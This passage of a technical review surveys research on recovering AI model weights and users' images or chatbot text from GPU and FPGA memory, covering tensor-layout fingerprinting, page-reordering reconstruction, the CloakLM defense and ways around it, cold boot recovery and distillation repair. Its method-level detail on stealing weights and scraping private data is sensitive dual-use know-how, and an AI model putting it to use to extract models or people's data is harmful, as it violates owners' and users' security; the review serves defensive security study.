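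The table also gives the sizes in the q5_0 format and the share that each GPU holds when a server splits every BF16 matrix between two GPUs.

| Matrix | Rows × columns | BF16 | q5_0 | BF16, each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 MiB | 11 MiB | 16 MiB |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8 MiB | 2.75 MiB | 4 MiB |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8 MiB | 2.75 MiB | 4 MiB |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 MiB | 11 MiB | 16 MiB |
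| Feed-forward gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 112 MiB | 38.5 MiB | 56 MiB |
| Feed-forward up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 112 MiB | 38.5 MiB | 56 MiB |
| Feed-forward down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 112 MiB | 38.5 MiB | 56 MiB |
| Whole layer | | 416 MiB | 143 MiB | 208 MiB |

In BF16, the sequence of tensor sizes 32, 8, 8, 32, 112, 112, 112 MiB repeats every 416 MiB (208 pages). The 32 repeats total 13,312 MiB. The token embedding and unembedding matrices add 1,002 MiB each. The only other tensors are 65 vectors of 8 KiB each. PyTorch puts tensors this small in separate segments, so they do not disturb the pattern.

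The actual spacing can be 420 MiB per layer instead of 416. PyTorch requests 20 MiB at a time for tensors between 1 and 10 MiB, so the key and value matrices can share a segment with 4 MiB left over. The spacing is still regular, but someone who assumed 416 MiB would be off by another 4 MiB with each layer.

Size alone does not identify every matrix. The query and output matrices share one size, the key and value matrices another, and the three feed-forward matrices a third, which leaves 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible assignments per layer. The software uses the same order in every layer, so the whole model also has only 24. Anyone who knows which program loaded the model can find the order in that program's source code.

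Different models can also have tensors of the same sizes. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with the same seven matrix shapes as Llama 3.1 8B. Only its vocabulary is smaller, so its token table takes up 250 MiB instead of 1,002 MiB. An observer who had found only the layers could not tell the two models apart by size.

### Fused, quantized and split models

Serving software may combine some of the seven matrices. vLLM combines the query, key and value matrices into one, and the feed-forward gate and up matrices into another. A layer then has four tensors of 48, 32, 224 and 112 MiB, still 416 MiB in total. vLLM stacks the matrices by rows, so the bytes of each matrix stay together in their original order. Cutting the 48 MiB tensor at 32 and 40 MiB recovers the query, key and value matrices.

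Quantized tensors are harder to find. In q5_0, tensor sizes are no longer multiples of 2 MiB, so tensors start and end in the middle of pages. The recognizable upper bytes of BF16 also disappear, but the 16-bit scale at the start of every 22-byte block creates a new repeating pattern. Sizes become ambiguous across formats, since a query matrix with 4-bit weights takes up 8 MiB, the same as a key matrix in BF16.

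Other quantized formats keep the scales in separate tensors, so an observer who finds the integers but not the scales has incomplete weights. *NeuroDeX* (2025) shows this problem in a related setting, the recovery of models from compiled programs. The address of each tensor was already known, so there was no need to search for boundaries. The recovered integer weights were still multiples of the real ones, with a different multiple for each layer. *NeuroDeX* corrected this by keeping the weights fixed and training only the multiples. This takes far less work than training a new model, but a format with a scale for every 32 weights would have about 250 million unknown scales in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

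Large models usually run on several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every matrix, so a dump from one of two GPUs contains half the weights and no complete layer. How the halves fit back together depends on how the software split them. It typically splits the query, key, value, gate and up matrices by rows, so one half follows the other. It splits the output and down matrices by columns, so each GPU holds half of every row. Rebuilding the attention output matrix would mean taking 4 KiB from each dump in turn, 4,096 times. If a server instead gives each GPU a set of whole layers, every dump contains complete layers in the usual order.

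There can also be more than two dumps, since a model can run across more than two GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, across four and eight GPUs. Jain and colleagues measured the speed of two-GPU systems but do not report trying to rebuild a model from them.

### Identifying the model from its statistics

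In an appendix to their study, Lin and colleagues tested whether a GPU memory dump can reveal which known model it contains. Their attack uses bit flips to let an ordinary program read all of a GPU's global memory. They demonstrated it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction turned off. The victim was a language model server that was still running, so the weights were live. On the same card, they observed that the system filled freed regions with zeros.

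They first built reference fingerprints for four openly available base models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. To find where each layer began, they ran the known models with distinctive padding added and looked for the padding in the dumps. They then calculated three numbers for each layer, namely the mean, the standard deviation and the share of weights equal to zero. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 96 numbers to represent about 8 billion weights. They calculated the same statistics for an unknown dump and compared the two lists with a weighted cosine similarity. The usual formula, for lists *a* and *b* with weights *w*, is

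S = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢaᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢbᵢ²)).

A score of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows scores for the version of each model that its developer tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations.

| Model in the dump | Llama 2 reference | Llama 3 reference | Mistral reference | Gemma reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
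| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.94 | −0.18 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemma Instruct | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.97 |

The method gave the correct family the highest score for all 11 models tested, four of which were the base models themselves. A complete dump of about 16 GB took roughly 1.5 minutes, and calculating and comparing the statistics took another 15 minutes. The method separated Llama 3 from Mistral by a wide margin even though their layers have identical sizes, so the values provide information that the layout does not.

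The margin between correct and incorrect matches was sometimes narrow. Lin and colleagues say that similarity within a family was above 0.99, but they report 0.97 for Gemma Instruct. Mistral Instruct scored 0.94 against Llama 2, a different family. If the library had contained no Mistral fingerprint, the method would have picked Llama 2 with a score nearly as high as Gemma's correct match. They do not report a test on a model from outside the four families, which an observer would face if a company used a private design.

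Cosine similarity is symmetric, so Mistral against Llama 2 should score about the same as Llama 2 against Mistral, but the first scores 0.94 and the second −0.05. The researchers probably scaled the statistics, or cut the dump into layers, differently for each reference. The appendix does not give enough detail to tell, and it does not list the weights in the formula.

Identifying a model's family also does not recover a copy of the model. Llama 2 Chat got the same score as the base Llama 2 model, so the fingerprint cannot distinguish a fine-tuned model from its parent. The fine-tuned weights were in the dump, but Lin and colleagues left rebuilding a working model to future work. All the models also kept their base model's layer structure. Oygenblik and colleagues warn in their paper on Zen that models from one family can differ so much in layers and weight counts that weights and structure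 are not enough to match them. Zen therefore also compares code.

Still, the fingerprint could give an observer the knowledge that Jain and colleagues' attacker starts with. The observer could identify the model family, then use its published shapes to search the dump for the tensors. No one appears to have combined these two steps.

### Rebuilding a model from physical pages

Jain and colleagues attempted the second step as part of testing CloakLM. They ran language models on vLLM on an NVIDIA L40S, a data center card with 46 GB of usable memory, and copied the memory while the server was running. The attacker in the experiment knew the model's architecture and had one correct pair of input and output. The procedure was as follows:

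1. Group physically contiguous pages into segments.
2. Put the segments in some order and run the resulting model on the known input.
3. If the output is wrong, try another order.

With vLLM's default settings, the researchers rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. This is the best direct evidence that someone can reassemble a language model without the host's records. Putting pages of weights in the wrong order would almost certainly change the output, so output that matches the original model's is good evidence that the copy is right.

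The paper leaves several important points unclear, beginning with the size. Jain and colleagues describe the 11 GB model as 16 Llama decoder layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only Llama model in their setup, 16 layers in BF16 come to

16 × 416 MiB = 6,656 MiB ≈ 7 GB.

Adding the token table and the output matrix gives about 9.1 GB, which is still too small. The difference could come from other data in the segments, a different number format or a larger Llama model, but the paper does not include an explanation. The researchers seem to have rebuilt a shortened model, because the full one has 32 layers and takes up 16 GB, and a copy missing half its layers could not be checked against the full model's known output.

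It is also unclear how the search finished in eight hours. At one trial per second, eight hours (28,800 seconds) is enough to try every order of seven segments (5,040 orders) but not of eight (40,320). Even a thousand trials per second would not be enough for 12 segments. Yet Llama 3.1 8B fills more than 7,600 pages, and if 91.41% contiguity means that about 9% of the joins between pages are broken, the model is in more than 600 pieces. Either there were far fewer segments, or the researchers used the architecture to rule out most orders before trying them. They do not report the number of segments or trials.

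Jain and colleagues also don't explain how the attacker knows where a segment ends. A dump in physical order puts pages side by side whether or not they belong together in the program, and only the page table shows which do. They list "meaningful virtual-to-physical layout information" among the assumptions behind existing attacks, but elsewhere say that the attacker has no page mappings. If their own test used such information, their reconstruction relied on more than raw bytes.

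### Where the dump method came from

Jain and colleagues credit their way of copying the memory to *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023). They describe that paper as showing that a separate host with a modified NVIDIA driver can copy a GPU's entire memory during idle moments on the PCIe bus, without access to the victim's machine, but the paper's main result is something else.

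Zhang and colleagues studied Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU among several customers. They found that the divisions still share one cache of recent address translations. A program in one division can crowd that cache and a program in another can measure the resulting delay, which gives two cooperating programs a covert channel, or hidden way to pass data. On a commercial cloud service, the channel carried about 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% of the bits correct. At that speed, sending the weights of Llama 3.1 8B would take 48 days, and the sender would already need to be running inside the victim's division with access to the weights.

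The paper describes a memory dumper in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues added a function to NVIDIA's driver, on a machine they controlled, that made the GPU's copying hardware send them the contents of its memory. They used the copies to study page tables and did not rebuild a model. Jain and colleagues may well have based their dumps on this tool, but the paper does not demonstrate copying from a separate host and is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model that way. The rebuilding experiment is best read as a test of what a physical dump reveals once someone has it.

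### Scrambling the layout

CloakLM tries to make such a dump useless by removing the regularity in the memory layout. When the server loads the model, CloakLM creates the layers in a random order, so neighboring addresses no longer mean neighboring layers. It then moves the 2 MB pages behind the weights to random physical locations, and can repeat this while the server runs. It also fills idle time on the bus with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying the memory. The GPU still finds the weights through its page table, so the model's answers do not change.

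Random page placement reduced contiguity from 91.41% to 2.38% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 95.57% to 1.57% for Qwen 3 14B. When Jain and colleagues repeated their rebuilding attack, they could not recover even a 64 MB model in eight hours, which had earlier been enough for 11 GB. A 64 MB model fills about 32 pages, which have roughly 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, so it is unsurprising that a search trying one order after another failed.

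The random layer order is meant to stop someone who records the bus as the model loads. The researchers lacked the hardware to record the bus, so they simulated the recording in software. Without protection, they reproduced Hermes's exact recovery of a small two-class image classifier. With random layer order, the recovered classifier's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The classifier is much smaller than the language models in the dump test.

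CloakLM took about 1.6 seconds to move the pages on one GPU and 3 seconds on two. Moving them once every 1,500 steps caused no measured slowdown in normal use. *UMLoad* found that contiguity improves speed, but CloakLM keeps each 2 MB page whole, and language models read weights in such large amounts that the order of the pages hardly affects speed. The extra bus traffic slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, and it raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

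### Stronger attackers

Jain and colleagues consider CloakLM successful if rebuilding the model takes more effort than training an equivalent one from scratch. Their test shows only that one unsophisticated search did not succeed within eight hours. A better attacker could avoid that search in at least three ways.

An attacker with a full memory dump could undo CloakLM's page scrambling by using the page table to put the pages back in the program's order. The layers would still be in random order, but each would be intact. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who can read the page table, and concede that such an attacker would defeat any defense based on layout alone. But this exclusion is hard to reconcile with a complete dump, because NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the same global memory as the weights. Zhang and colleagues extracted the page tables of every running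 program from their dumps, and noted that the tables' regular structure made this efficient. Their cards were older than the L40S, but Lin and colleagues also found page tables in the memory of the A6000.

Another method is to compare the dump with a public model. Many companies fine-tune a public model, which often changes each weight only slightly. Each 2 MB page holds about a million BF16 weights, which is more than enough to match it to the right part of the public model, whatever order the pages are in. CloakLM would then do little to protect the model's layout. This method would not work on a model trained from scratch by the company, because there would be no public copy to compare.

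An attacker could also group pages by matrix before trying any orders, since pages from one matrix should contain values with similar statistics. The attacker could calculate the number of pages in each group from the known shapes. This could greatly shrink the search, though it might not be enough to order the pages within a matrix. Jain and colleagues did not test any of these approaches, so the 64 MB result is weak evidence of how well CloakLM would resist an attacker who had studied it.

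Moving the pages repeatedly adds some protection. If pages move during a dump, the copy may contain some pages twice and miss others, and its page table might not match the rest of the dump. Moving pages would help most when copying is slow, which is a reason to combine it with the extra bus traffic.

### Memory in confidential-computing mode

CloakLM is meant to supplement confidential computing, a GPU mode that blocks the host machine's owner from reading the GPU's memory. How well this mode protects against a dump depends on how the attacker accesses the memory.

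The best evidence concerns NVIDIA's H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the cores to use them. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected part of the memory, and the system encrypts the user's data before it crosses the bus, so copying the memory from outside the protected virtual machine should fail. But the virtual machine holds the data and has full control of the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it bypasses the protection.

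Gu and colleagues say the mode is not designed to stop someone from opening the chip package and reading the memory directly, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues see CloakLM as filling this gap, because anyone who succeeded would find the weights in plain form.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, still leaves GPU memory unencrypted. Jain and colleagues say it does, but the study they cite tested only the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 introduced memory encryption, although its researchers could not get access to one in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell's B200, and they measured speed without checking any security property. Their introduction says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what protected mode encrypts has only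 the PCIe bus, the command channel and the links between GPUs, and does not include the memory chips. This open question matters mainly for physical attacks, because a GPU with encrypted memory would still decrypt the weights for any program allowed to read them.

The mode now slows servers less than it used to. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at 10% to 20% and give this as a reason why most servers run without the mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only 1% to 3% in the rate at which well-configured B200 servers generated text, though unsuitable settings could raise the loss to 30% or 40%. If more operators turn the mode on, fewer servers will allow the kind of dump from the host used in these experiments. Lin and colleagues did not test their attack with the mode on and list the mode's effect as unknown.

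## Experiments on models and images left behind after a program ends

The dumps in the previous section came from running programs. Fewer studies read what remained after the program closed or the computer lost power. They recovered pictures more convincingly than weights. A picture's regular structure makes it easier to find in a dump, and people can still make out a damaged one, whereas a few badly damaged weights can stop a model from working.

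### Finding a picture in leftover GPU memory

The best-known method comes from the 2017 version of *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, which tested whether one user of a shared computer could see what another had been viewing. A program without special privileges filled free GPU memory with the byte FF, waited for another program to release its memory, and copied what that program had left.

The researchers cut the copied memory into 4 KB blocks and discarded those containing only FF, which nothing had overwritten, or only 00, which something had cleared. They joined adjacent remaining blocks into larger pieces called tiles. Because FF is also the code for white, discarding FF blocks can remove white areas of a picture, but the effect is like trimming the margins of a page.

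The next step separated pixels from other data. Desktop programs usually store a pixel as four bytes, for red, green, blue and transparency. The transparency byte is almost always 00 or FF. The researchers kept a block if more than 20% of the bytes in the first or last position of each group of four had one of those values. They also used the position to work out the order of the colors.

The researchers then had to find the picture's width. Each row of a picture looks much like the row above, so the values nearly repeat once per row. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, can detect this repetition. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, the tile has 786,432 pixels, and the strongest waves repeat 768 times across the tile, or a multiple of 768 times.

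Real tiles usually contain some unrelated data before or after the picture, which changes the spacing between the strong waves. With 10,240 extra pixels, the spacing in this example would be

796,672 ÷ 1,024 = 778,

which would give the wrong number of rows. The researchers solved this by applying a second Fourier transform to the result of the first. The second transform measures the spacing and has its highest peak at 796,672 ÷ 778 = 1,024, which is the correct width.

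Last, they found where the rows start. If the tile begins partway through a row, the picture appears shifted sideways, with its true left and right edges meeting somewhere in the middle. The program compared each column with its neighbor and treated the largest difference as the edge. Processing the largest tile (15 MB) took 13 milliseconds.

### What the desktop programs left

The researchers first tested the method on a small program that loaded 29 photographs into GPU memory and closed without clearing it. The method recovered all 29, at sizes from 1,024 × 768 down to 64 × 48 pixels. In each test, it also found 7 to 28 pictures that the program had never loaded, probably from other software running at the same time. The method still recovered 23 of the 29 photographs after the researchers added so much random noise that people could barely recognize them.

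In a second test, the photographs belonged to one virtual machine, and a second virtual machine later received the same GPU. The researchers recovered 25 photographs completely and two partially. The other two were missing. They attribute the losses to the longer delay, during which other activity overwrote some of the memory.

The researchers then tried four ordinary programs. They recovered 113 image fragments after someone had viewed a Gmail inbox in Google Chrome and closed the browser. The fragments included the email address in the browser tab, senders' names and the first words of messages. Software that detected text and faces narrowed the 113 fragments to 31, including all the useful ones. Chrome draws a page as many small tiles and discards some of them, so no complete page survived. Firefox left one large block of the page instead. The researchers also recovered an account balance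 and a credit card number from a banking site.

Adobe Reader left lines of text and pieces of figures, some of them from pages that were not on the screen. The image editor GIMP left nearly whole pictures after some filters and nothing after others. Some of these pictures had vertical stripes because GIMP used an unusual pixel format, but the rows still lined up, and shrinking the pictures to a quarter of their width removed the stripes. Matlab, a program for scientific computing, left fragments of a picture, flipped along its diagonal because Matlab stores images by columns.

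The evidence is strongest for the 29 photographs because the researchers knew what they had put in memory, although they do not report comparing pixels. For websites, they counted the words and faces that their software found, from 215 words for Yahoo to 826 for Facebook. They do not report how many words were on each page, so these counts do not show how much of each page they recovered.

None of the tests involved machine learning. Matlab came closest, because it placed a picture on the GPU as a matrix for general computation. The method would need changes to find a neural network's input, which usually has three color channels and no transparency byte. If the software has converted the pixels to 32-bit floating-point numbers, the transparency test would probably discard them. The GIMP results suggest the width-finding step would still work.

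The tests used two AMD cards and one NVIDIA card with drivers from about 2015. AMD disclosed the same kind of leak in 2025. It affected many Ryzen processors and products as recent as the Radeon RX 7000 cards until AMD fixed its Linux driver. Lin and colleagues found only zeros in freed regions on the NVIDIA A6000, so the method would probably fail there. No one appears to have repeated the image experiments on current drivers.

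### Input images on accelerator boards

The closest test on a machine learning workload used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. In *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024) ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on AMD's ZCU104 board using Vitis AI, AMD's software for running neural networks on FPGAs. The board's Linux system did not erase a program's memory when the program ended, and another user could find out which physical addresses the program had used.

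After the ResNet-50 process had ended, the researchers copied the memory that had held its heap. They searched the copy for readable text and found "resnet50_pt", the model's name in Vitis AI, in a file path. This took much less work than Lin and colleagues' statistical fingerprint, but it only works if the developer has kept a recognizable name, so it would not identify a fine-tuned ResNet-50 whose file had been renamed.

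To recover the input image, the researchers first ran the same model on an image filled with the byte 55. The long sequence of 55s in the dump showed how far into the heap the image began. This offset stayed the same for other images because the software laid out its memory the same way each time and the system did not randomize it. The researchers then read the victim's image from that offset. AiP located input buffers through a running program's records, but this method needs only a trial run of the same software.

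The published evidence for the recovered image is limited. The researchers replaced part of the victim's test image with FF bytes, and the dump they show contains a long run of FF at the expected place, which shows that the image data remained in memory after the program ended. They also report reconstructing the image, but they give no measure of how closely it matched the original, and they describe results for only one model. They say the attack also worked on a second board, the ZCU102.

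The paper's abstract and list of contributions also suggest that it recovers private data beyond images, and the list names weights. But the experiments show no recovered weights, and the dump was probably too small to contain them all. Based on the addresses in the paper, the heap was about 23 MB, while ResNet-50's roughly 25.6 million weights take up more than 25 MB even at one byte each. The heap also belonged to the program on the board's Arm processor, so the leftover image was effectively in host memory. AMD acknowledged the problem in August 2023.

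*Resurrection Attack* (Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the ZCU102's memory protection unit would prevent such leaks. While the protected program was running, the unit blocked other programs from accessing its memory. After the protected program ended, its data remained in memory, and another program could read it whether protection was off or had passed to the new program. The researchers recovered only test keywords they had written themselves, so the study demonstrates the leak but not the recovery of a model.

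### Why a picture survives decay

Dynamic memory (DRAM), the type used for most main memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away unless the hardware keeps refreshing it, so leftover data in unrefreshed memory decays gradually. In *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues measured how long data lasted on Alveo U280 cards, which are FPGA accelerators for data centers. An image was still recognizable about 18 minutes after its user had logged out. At that point, about 86% of the bits were correct, but fewer than 1% of the 32-bit values were.

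The two figures fit together. If each bit independently has an 86% chance of being right, the chance that all 32 bits of a value are right is

0.86³² ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

An 8-bit value has about a 30% chance of being fully correct, and a 16-bit value about 9%. The overall shape in a picture is still visible despite errors in the other 70% of its 8-bit values, because a wrong bit changes only one color of one pixel. A file of 32-bit weights in the same condition would have almost no correct values, and many would be wrong by enormous factors.

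Small on-chip memories can retain data exactly over shorter periods. Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, the undated page for a webinar by Madabhushi, describes recovering a complete 176-byte set of encryption keys from an FPGA's on-chip memory after the program that wrote it had exited. The page lists model weights as data that such memory might also retain, but reports recovering only the keys.

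### Weights from a computer that had lost power

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of damaged weights. The target was an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into another computer, here a Raspberry Pi. The researchers copied the Raspberry Pi's main memory but did not read the stick's own memory, so their results concern host memory.

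The attack is a cold boot attack, which works because very cold memory loses its data slowly after the power is cut. It recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Repeating the attack five times and taking the majority value for each bit did not help, because the same bits failed each time.

OpenVINO, Intel's software for the stick, stores a model as two files. One describes the architecture in XML, a text format with labeled tags, and the other contains the weights in layer order. Encrypting the files did not prevent the attack, because OpenVINO decrypts them in the Raspberry Pi's memory.

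The architecture file was easy to recover. The researchers searched for the tags that mark its start and end, checked that every opened tag had a matching closing tag, and corrected damaged words with a dictionary. This worked every time. The architecture gave them the number of weights to look for, and they then proceeded as follows:

1. Read the dump eight bytes at a time, which is the size of two 32-bit weights.
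2. If the eight bytes are not valid text, keep them as two weights. If they are valid text, discard the weights collected so far and start again.
3. When the count reaches the expected number, accept the result if at least 90% of the values are between −5 and 5.

If applied literally, the second step would reject most real models. Two weights are both positive about a quarter of the time, and each weight's last byte is then valid text. The other six bytes are all below 128, the range of basic text characters, about one time in 64. About one pair in 256 would therefore pass as text and restart the search. A model with 60,000 weights has 30,000 pairs, so the search would never finish. The published code presumably applies a looser test than the one printed in the paper.

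Won and colleagues report that 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong, or 400 in a model with a million weights. They attacked each of six small image-recognition networks 100 times. They measured the damage as the relative accuracy drop,

(original accuracy − recovered accuracy) ÷ original accuracy.

The recovered models lost at most 0.5% of their original accuracy, so a model that was originally 80% accurate would still score at least 79.6%. Some of the recovered models scored slightly higher than the originals.

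The 0.04% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's bit error rates, though both imply light damage. The researchers report that a bit changed from 1 to 0 with a probability of 0.0000027, and from 0 to 1 about thirty times less often. At those rates, even a weight made up entirely of ones would have less than a 0.01% chance of containing an error. The two figures may count errors differently, but the paper does not explain the gap.

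### One wrong exponent bit

The effect of an error on a weight depends heavily on which bit is wrong, as it does for Yamamoto and Matsuura's cached values. A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.05.

| Flipped bit | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.049999997 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.034 |
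| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.0000000000000000000027 |
| Highest exponent bit | 17 followed by 36 zeros |

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight as large as the one in the last row, that one product is far larger than all the others, and values in later layers can exceed the largest number the format can represent. The software then produces infinity or "not a number", and the model gives no usable answer. Errors in the mantissa are much smaller, and they partly cancel out because some are positive and others negative.

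Won and colleagues corrected these extreme values based on the normal range of weights. They halved any weight outside −5 to 5 until it was inside that range, and doubled any weight with an absolute value below 0.00001 until it was above that threshold. Halving keeps the mantissa, but the weight's original size remains unknown. For the last row of the table, halving stops at 3.2, still 64 times too large.

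If the neuron's inputs are all about 1, this leaves an error of about 3.15 in its total. Many small errors would add up to the same amount only if there were a great many of them. When each weight has an independent random error of about 0.01, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of weights, and reaching the same size takes about 100,000 of them:

√100,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3.2.

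Replacing the damaged weight with zero would be safer in this example, since the error would then be only 0.05.

Most errors in cold memory were changes from 1 to 0, which do less harm. In the exponent, such a change shrinks a weight, often almost to zero. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 2, so only a change from 0 to 1 can make such a weight enormous, and those changes were rare in the experiment.

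### Repairing a badly damaged copy

To see what would happen with a less careful attack, Won and colleagues also worked with error rates from an earlier cold boot study. There, 1% of ones became zeros and 0.1% of zeros became ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of weights with at least one wrong bit would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ × 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 16%.

The relative accuracy drop reached 0.7, which would take a model from 80% accuracy to 24%. The researchers attribute this to mantissa errors, which are hard to detect because the damaged weights still look normal, but they did not test mantissa and exponent errors separately. At these rates, about one weight in a thousand would have its highest exponent bit flipped, and the halving rule would leave most of those weights between 2.5 and 5 in absolute value. Such weights could account for much of the lost accuracy.

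The researchers repaired the copies with knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. They first set every out-of-range weight to zero. They then gave the same images to the original model and the damaged copy, and adjusted the copy's weights until its outputs resembled the original's. For an image with possible classes *i*, the training reduced the quantity

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

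where *pᵢ* is the probability the original assigns to class *i* and *qᵢ* is the copy's probability. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly.

Distillation does not need the original training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the researchers used 10,000 unlabeled pictures from a different collection. In their preferred version, they skipped a random selection of the copy's weight updates at each step to keep it from fitting the few available pictures too closely. Accuracy still dropped by 3% to 8%, depending on the network.

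The damaged weights were still a useful starting point. The researchers also trained new networks from scratch, using the recovered architecture and a tenth of the original training data. Accuracy dropped by 34% to 36% for three of the six networks trained this way, compared with 4% to 7% when distillation on the same amount of data started from the damaged weights. The published figures for the other three are above 1, which is impossible for this measure, so they may be percentages.

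This repair requires access to the original model as well as the dump. The attacker has to run thousands of images through the original and see its probability for every class, not just its final answer. The attacker can do this with a stolen or borrowed device that can be switched back on. Someone with only the dump could correct impossible values but could not use distillation.

A repaired copy performs like the original but has different weights. Slow training brought the first and last layers closer to the original than the middle ones. In some large layers, the difference between the two sets of weights was larger than the original weights. The researchers also tested adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. When they built these using the lightly damaged copy of one network, about 98% also fooled the original. After heavy damage and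 distillation, the rate was 82% to 89%. Reconstructing training images worked much less well from lightly damaged models than from the originals.

### Newer number formats and missing pages

All of these networks were small and used 32-bit weights, so their error rates do not carry over directly to current language models. Half the bits in BF16 are exponent bits, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a single flip can change it by at most 128 steps, but flips can still corrupt the scale factors that weights share.

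Leftover data often has gaps as well as wrong bits, because a new program overwrites only some pages. A gap in a picture leaves a blank band. In the query matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, one missing 2 MB page removes 256 of the 4,096 rows. An attacker who knows the length of the gap can fill it with zeros to keep the remaining rows in place, but in a dump without page boundaries, one missing byte would misalign every number after it. For a fine-tuned model, the attacker could instead fill the gap with the same rows from the public original. None of these experiments measured how many missing pages a model can tolerate, and DeepFreeze's procedure assumes one unbroken run of weights.

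### Leftover data on data center GPUs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered weights or images from leftover data on a data center GPU. The recent experiments that recovered weights from GPU memory did so while the programs were still running, and the U280 is an FPGA card rather than a GPU.

One possible reason is that drivers for these GPUs are more likely to erase memory. AMD lists its Instinct data center GPUs as unaffected by the leak it disclosed in 2025, and said it did not believe the problem affected products using ROCm, its software for general GPU computing. A 2019 change to AMD's Linux driver (Kuehling, *drm/amdgpu*) had already made the driver wipe memory used by compute programs when they released it. The driver had previously cleared memory when allocating it to a program, which was slow and missed memory that the system reused in other ways.

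The 2019 change, which wiped memory on release, did not guarantee clean memory for the next program. OSV's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that newly allocated compute memory could still contain remnants of page tables. The flaw was discovered because the stale values crashed RCCL, AMD's library for passing data between GPUs. Linux developers published the fix in May 2026. The entry does not report that anyone recovered a user's data.

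According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, GPU memory is scrubbed when the driver first initializes the GPU, but not if the GPU is already initialized. Servers normally keep their GPUs initialized between jobs, so this scrub does not clear one job's data before the next job starts.

A recent test on consumer software suggests that recovering data can depend heavily on whether the program has ended. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, researchers placed unique markers in prompts to a language model that ran partly on a GPU. They found nine markers in host memory right after a request, and all sixteen after two more requests to the same server. Once the server process had ended, they found none in the memory regions they examined. They searched only host memory, so the test doesn't show whether anything remained on the GPU.

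## Experiments that recover chatbot replies from on-chip memory

A GPU's on-chip memory is thousands of times smaller than its global memory, and kernels constantly overwrite it. In January 2024, two teams nevertheless used leftover on-chip data to recover text that a language model was processing. Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits read a chatbot's replies from local memory through a flaw they named LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). A team at TU Berlin recovered text from registers.

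Both teams already had a copy of the model, so they only needed to recover the data that changes between conversations. At the first and last steps of a language model, a single list of numbers is enough to identify a token, and that list fits in on-chip memory.

### How the last layer reveals a token

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Its input is a vector, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the conversation so far. Its weights form a matrix with one row per token. If *hⱼ* is the *j*th number in the vector and *Wᵢⱼ* is the *j*th weight in the row for token *i*, the token's score is

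zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ.

The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, usually one with a high score.

Suppose the vector has only three values, (2, −1, 0.5), and the vocabulary has four tokens. The score for "Paris" is

(1.5 × 2) + (−1 × −1) + (0 × 0.5) = 4.

The table also shows the scores for a copy of the vector with one wrong value and for unrelated data mistaken for the vector.

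| Token | Row of the matrix | True vector (2, −1, 0.5) | Damaged copy (2, −1, 2) | Unrelated data (−1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.5, −1, 0 | **4.0** | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| London | 1, −1, 1 | 3.5 | **5.0** | 1.0 |
| the | 0, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| bread | −1, 0.5, 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | **5.0** |

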